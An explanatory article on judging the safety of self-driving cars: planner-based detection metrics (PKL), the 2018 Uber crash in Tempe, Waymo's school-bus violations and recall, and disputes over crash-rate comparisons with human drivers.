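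Many planners return a single path instead of probabilities, and the KL-divergence between two different paths is infinite. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) blurs each path slightly, so the score grows with the squared distance between the two. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL-divergence because the controller or the data may contain little randomness.

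Many planners assign each candidate path a number, called its cost, and choose the path with the lowest. Another variant, from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), measures how much a detector's errors change those costs, even if the chosen path stays the same. In one scene, phantom objects near the car changed the costs drastically but barely moved the path, so the PKL score was close to perfect. In a slightly different scene, such errors could have changed the planner's choice.

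A company should therefore calculate these scores with the planner it will put in the car, and recalculate them when the planner changes. It should also list the worst frames, because the average can hide them. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 samples, so one frame with a PKL of 50 raises the average by less than 0.01. Both runs use the same planner, so a flaw in it affects both and can leave the score at zero.

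### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street, away from any crosswalk, and street lights lit the dry road. The car had radar, cameras and a laser scanner (lidar), and it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table uses the timeline from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last column shows roughly how hard the car would have had to brake from each point in the timeline to stop before reaching her, estimated from the recorded speeds.

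| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | 2 |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary | 2 |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane | 3 to 4 |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4 |
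| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4 |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 7 |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8 |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to stop |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. Without them it could not tell that the woman was moving sideways, so it used a default prediction for each label. It treated "other" objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so in neither case did it predict that she would move in front of the car.

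By default, the software did not predict that people would cross the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard braking, because engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent stops. The operator was supposed to take over during that second. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the system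 recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h, if the brakes had reached that deceleration immediately.

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's limited oversight.

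Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from six months later, which kept an object's past positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. That version identified her as a pedestrian 88 meters away and stopped in time. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory's track test with a standard car produced results similar to Volvo's.

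### Which tests would have caught it

The earlier steps of an evaluation would have caught parts of this failure. The table applies only if each test included a scene like the one in Tempe.

| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Recall that ignores labels | Almost no misses, since the system kept tracking an object where she was |
| Recall for pedestrians | A miss in every frame, hidden in the average over thousands of people |
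| Recall on a slice of people pushing bicycles | A high miss rate, if the slice had enough people and the problem was common |
| Recall weighted by criticality | A heavily weighted miss, if the test required the right label |
| PKL with the original planner | Little change, since that planner's input has no labels |
| PKL with Uber's planner | A large change, since a steady "pedestrian" label could have led it to predict the crossing |
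| Track test with a mannequin pushing a bicycle | A collision, unless the operator stepped in |

"Bicycle" is a reasonable label for a person pushing one, but Uber's predictor treated the two very differently, so a score that gives partial credit for a similar label would have understated the danger.

Only the track test would have exercised the one-second delay. PKL would not have, because the delay followed the emergency in both runs.

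### Driverless cars and school buses

A car can also recognize what is in front of it and still do the wrong thing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up buses. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes treated a car that was already yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

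According to Waymo, the fault was in prediction and planning. Even if the detector had labeled the bus, its lights and its stop arm correctly in every frame, giving a PKL of zero, the car would still have left.

Events continued after the fix:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | The regulator opens an investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) |
| November 5 to 17, 2025 | Waymo updates the software in all affected cars |
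| December 10, 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, citing 12 traffic citations and no collisions |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate |

Austin's school district recorded 19 violations. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, and five came after Waymo told the district that its software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

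In the January case, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the immediate cause was instead a human mistake. But the car had to ask a remote assistant about the bus's signals, which suggests that its software was unsure about them. That uncertainty would be a perception problem.

NHTSA has found that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it identified happened after the software fix was completed on November 17, 2025. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside the company can yet say whether perception, planning or remote assistance was mainly at fault. The NTSB is also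 still investigating, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Engineers with the recordings could find the cause of each incident by rerunning it in simulation with the bus and its signals labeled correctly. If the simulated car stays stopped, the original error was in perception. If it drives past the bus again, the error was in a later stage of the driving system.

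### Why a car can be safer than its detector

The strongest objection to judging a car by its detector's misses is that the car has other ways to find and avoid people. A detector that misses a child in one camera frame may find the child in the next, and lidar or radar may find someone the camera missed. A planner can slow the car beside parked vans even if the detector has found no one there. Driverless cars also remove the risk of a driver who is drunk, texting or asleep.

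The benefit of combining sensors depends on whether their errors share a cause. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss 10 percent of people. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same person one time in a thousand. But if half of each sensor's misses happen because a van hides the person from all of them, the three together miss about 5 percent. More sensors can help with darkness or reflective strips, but they help very little when a child is completely hidden, and avoiding a collision then depends on the car's speed.

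In Tempe, three kinds of sensor and a tracker did not prevent the crash. The car lost the benefit of tracking whenever it changed an object's label, and it delayed its response instead of planning cautiously. Uber changed both behaviors after the crash, and in simulation the car then stopped in time. The objection holds for a car whose engineers have made these layers work together, and crash records are the best way to check whether they have.

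### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo has compared its cars' crash record with that of human drivers, using more than 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance (841 fewer) and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer). These figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes and about three serious ones. With so few serious crashes, the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

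Waymo's researchers reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that, over the first 56.7 million miles, its cars were in 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers, and 82 percent fewer that injured a cyclist. By March 2026, after 220 million miles, the reduction for pedestrians was 93 percent, according to Quartz (2026). Although research detectors miss many people, this fleet is in far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers are.

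Other groups have checked the comparison, and the table shows their results alongside those of an early Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, as summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The insurance study, which involved the reinsurer Swiss Re, appears in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). IIHS, the insurers' research group, published its comparison in July 2026, and the table takes those figures from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

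| Study | Miles (millions) | What it counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's early study | 7.1 | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| Waymo's early study | 7.1 | Crashes with any injury | 80% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 | Injury claims, against all drivers | 92% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 | Injury claims, against the newest cars | 90% |
| IIHS | About 50 | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |

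IIHS found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68 percent reduction. This is smaller than Waymo's 82 percent partly because IIHS counts minor crashes, for which Waymo's early study also found a smaller advantage.

The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo probably drove few miles in Austin before 2025, so that result may be mostly chance, but a company entering a new city should not assume that its average will hold there.

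### Disputes over the human benchmark

Critics mostly question the human crash rate used in the comparison. People often don't report small crashes, while companies running driverless cars must report theirs to the federal government. Researchers therefore adjust the human rate upward, and how much safer driverless cars appear depends partly on that adjustment. The adjustment matters less for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

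The human crash data also has to come from similar roads. Waymo's cars drive only on streets the company has mapped, so a national average would be a poor benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, and IIHS used about 222 billion human miles from the same places and years. Even within a city, robotaxis may drive at different hours and on busier streets than the average resident.

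The choice of human drivers also matters, because an average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo's advantage in injury claims fell from 92 to 90 percent when the insurance study compared it with only the newest cars, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of that advantage. None of these comparisons uses a sober, attentive driver, which would be a harder standard.

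Hughes (2026) argues in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The statistics also leave out some harms, such as delays to emergency vehicles, which rarely appear in federal crash reports (The Verge Today, 2026). In March 2026, for example, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

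None of these objections comes close to explaining a 92 percent drop in pedestrian injuries. The insurance claims don't depend on police reports, and IIHS is independent of Waymo, which weakens two of the objections. In the cities Waymo serves, these records are better evidence of its cars' overall safety than any detector score.

### Rare cases inside a good average

Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes that injured a pedestrian, five of them involving a child stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Suppose the fleet had eight crashes, made up of five of that kind and three others. The fleet would show a 92 percent reduction overall but be no better than people at avoiding the half-hidden child. The published averages don't show whether this is the case.

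In one crash of this kind, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). A single crash cannot establish a rate. To estimate one, investigators would need to know how many children have run out in front of Waymo's cars and, for comparison, how often human drivers hit children in the same situation.

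Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had hit nobody while passing stopped school buses, so those violations did not change its crash rate. Human drivers who pass a stopped bus usually hit no one either, but the law forbids it because a child is occasionally crossing.

An average over past miles also covers software that the company has since replaced. The release that caused the school-bus problem went out about a month after Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles, so none of those miles were driven with it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop there about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could only have shown that the death rate was below one per 187,000 miles, while the human rate is about one per 92 million.

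Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies' cars, and no evidence about the driver-assistance systems that failed to brake for mannequins. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports driverless crashes, but it compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, because calculating rates would require each company's mileage.

An evaluator with access to a fleet's records should ask for data on encounters as well as crashes, because the many encounters in which nobody is hurt also provide evidence. For each software version, for example, the company could report how many children its cars encountered near parked vehicles, how far away each child was when first detected, and how hard the car had to brake.
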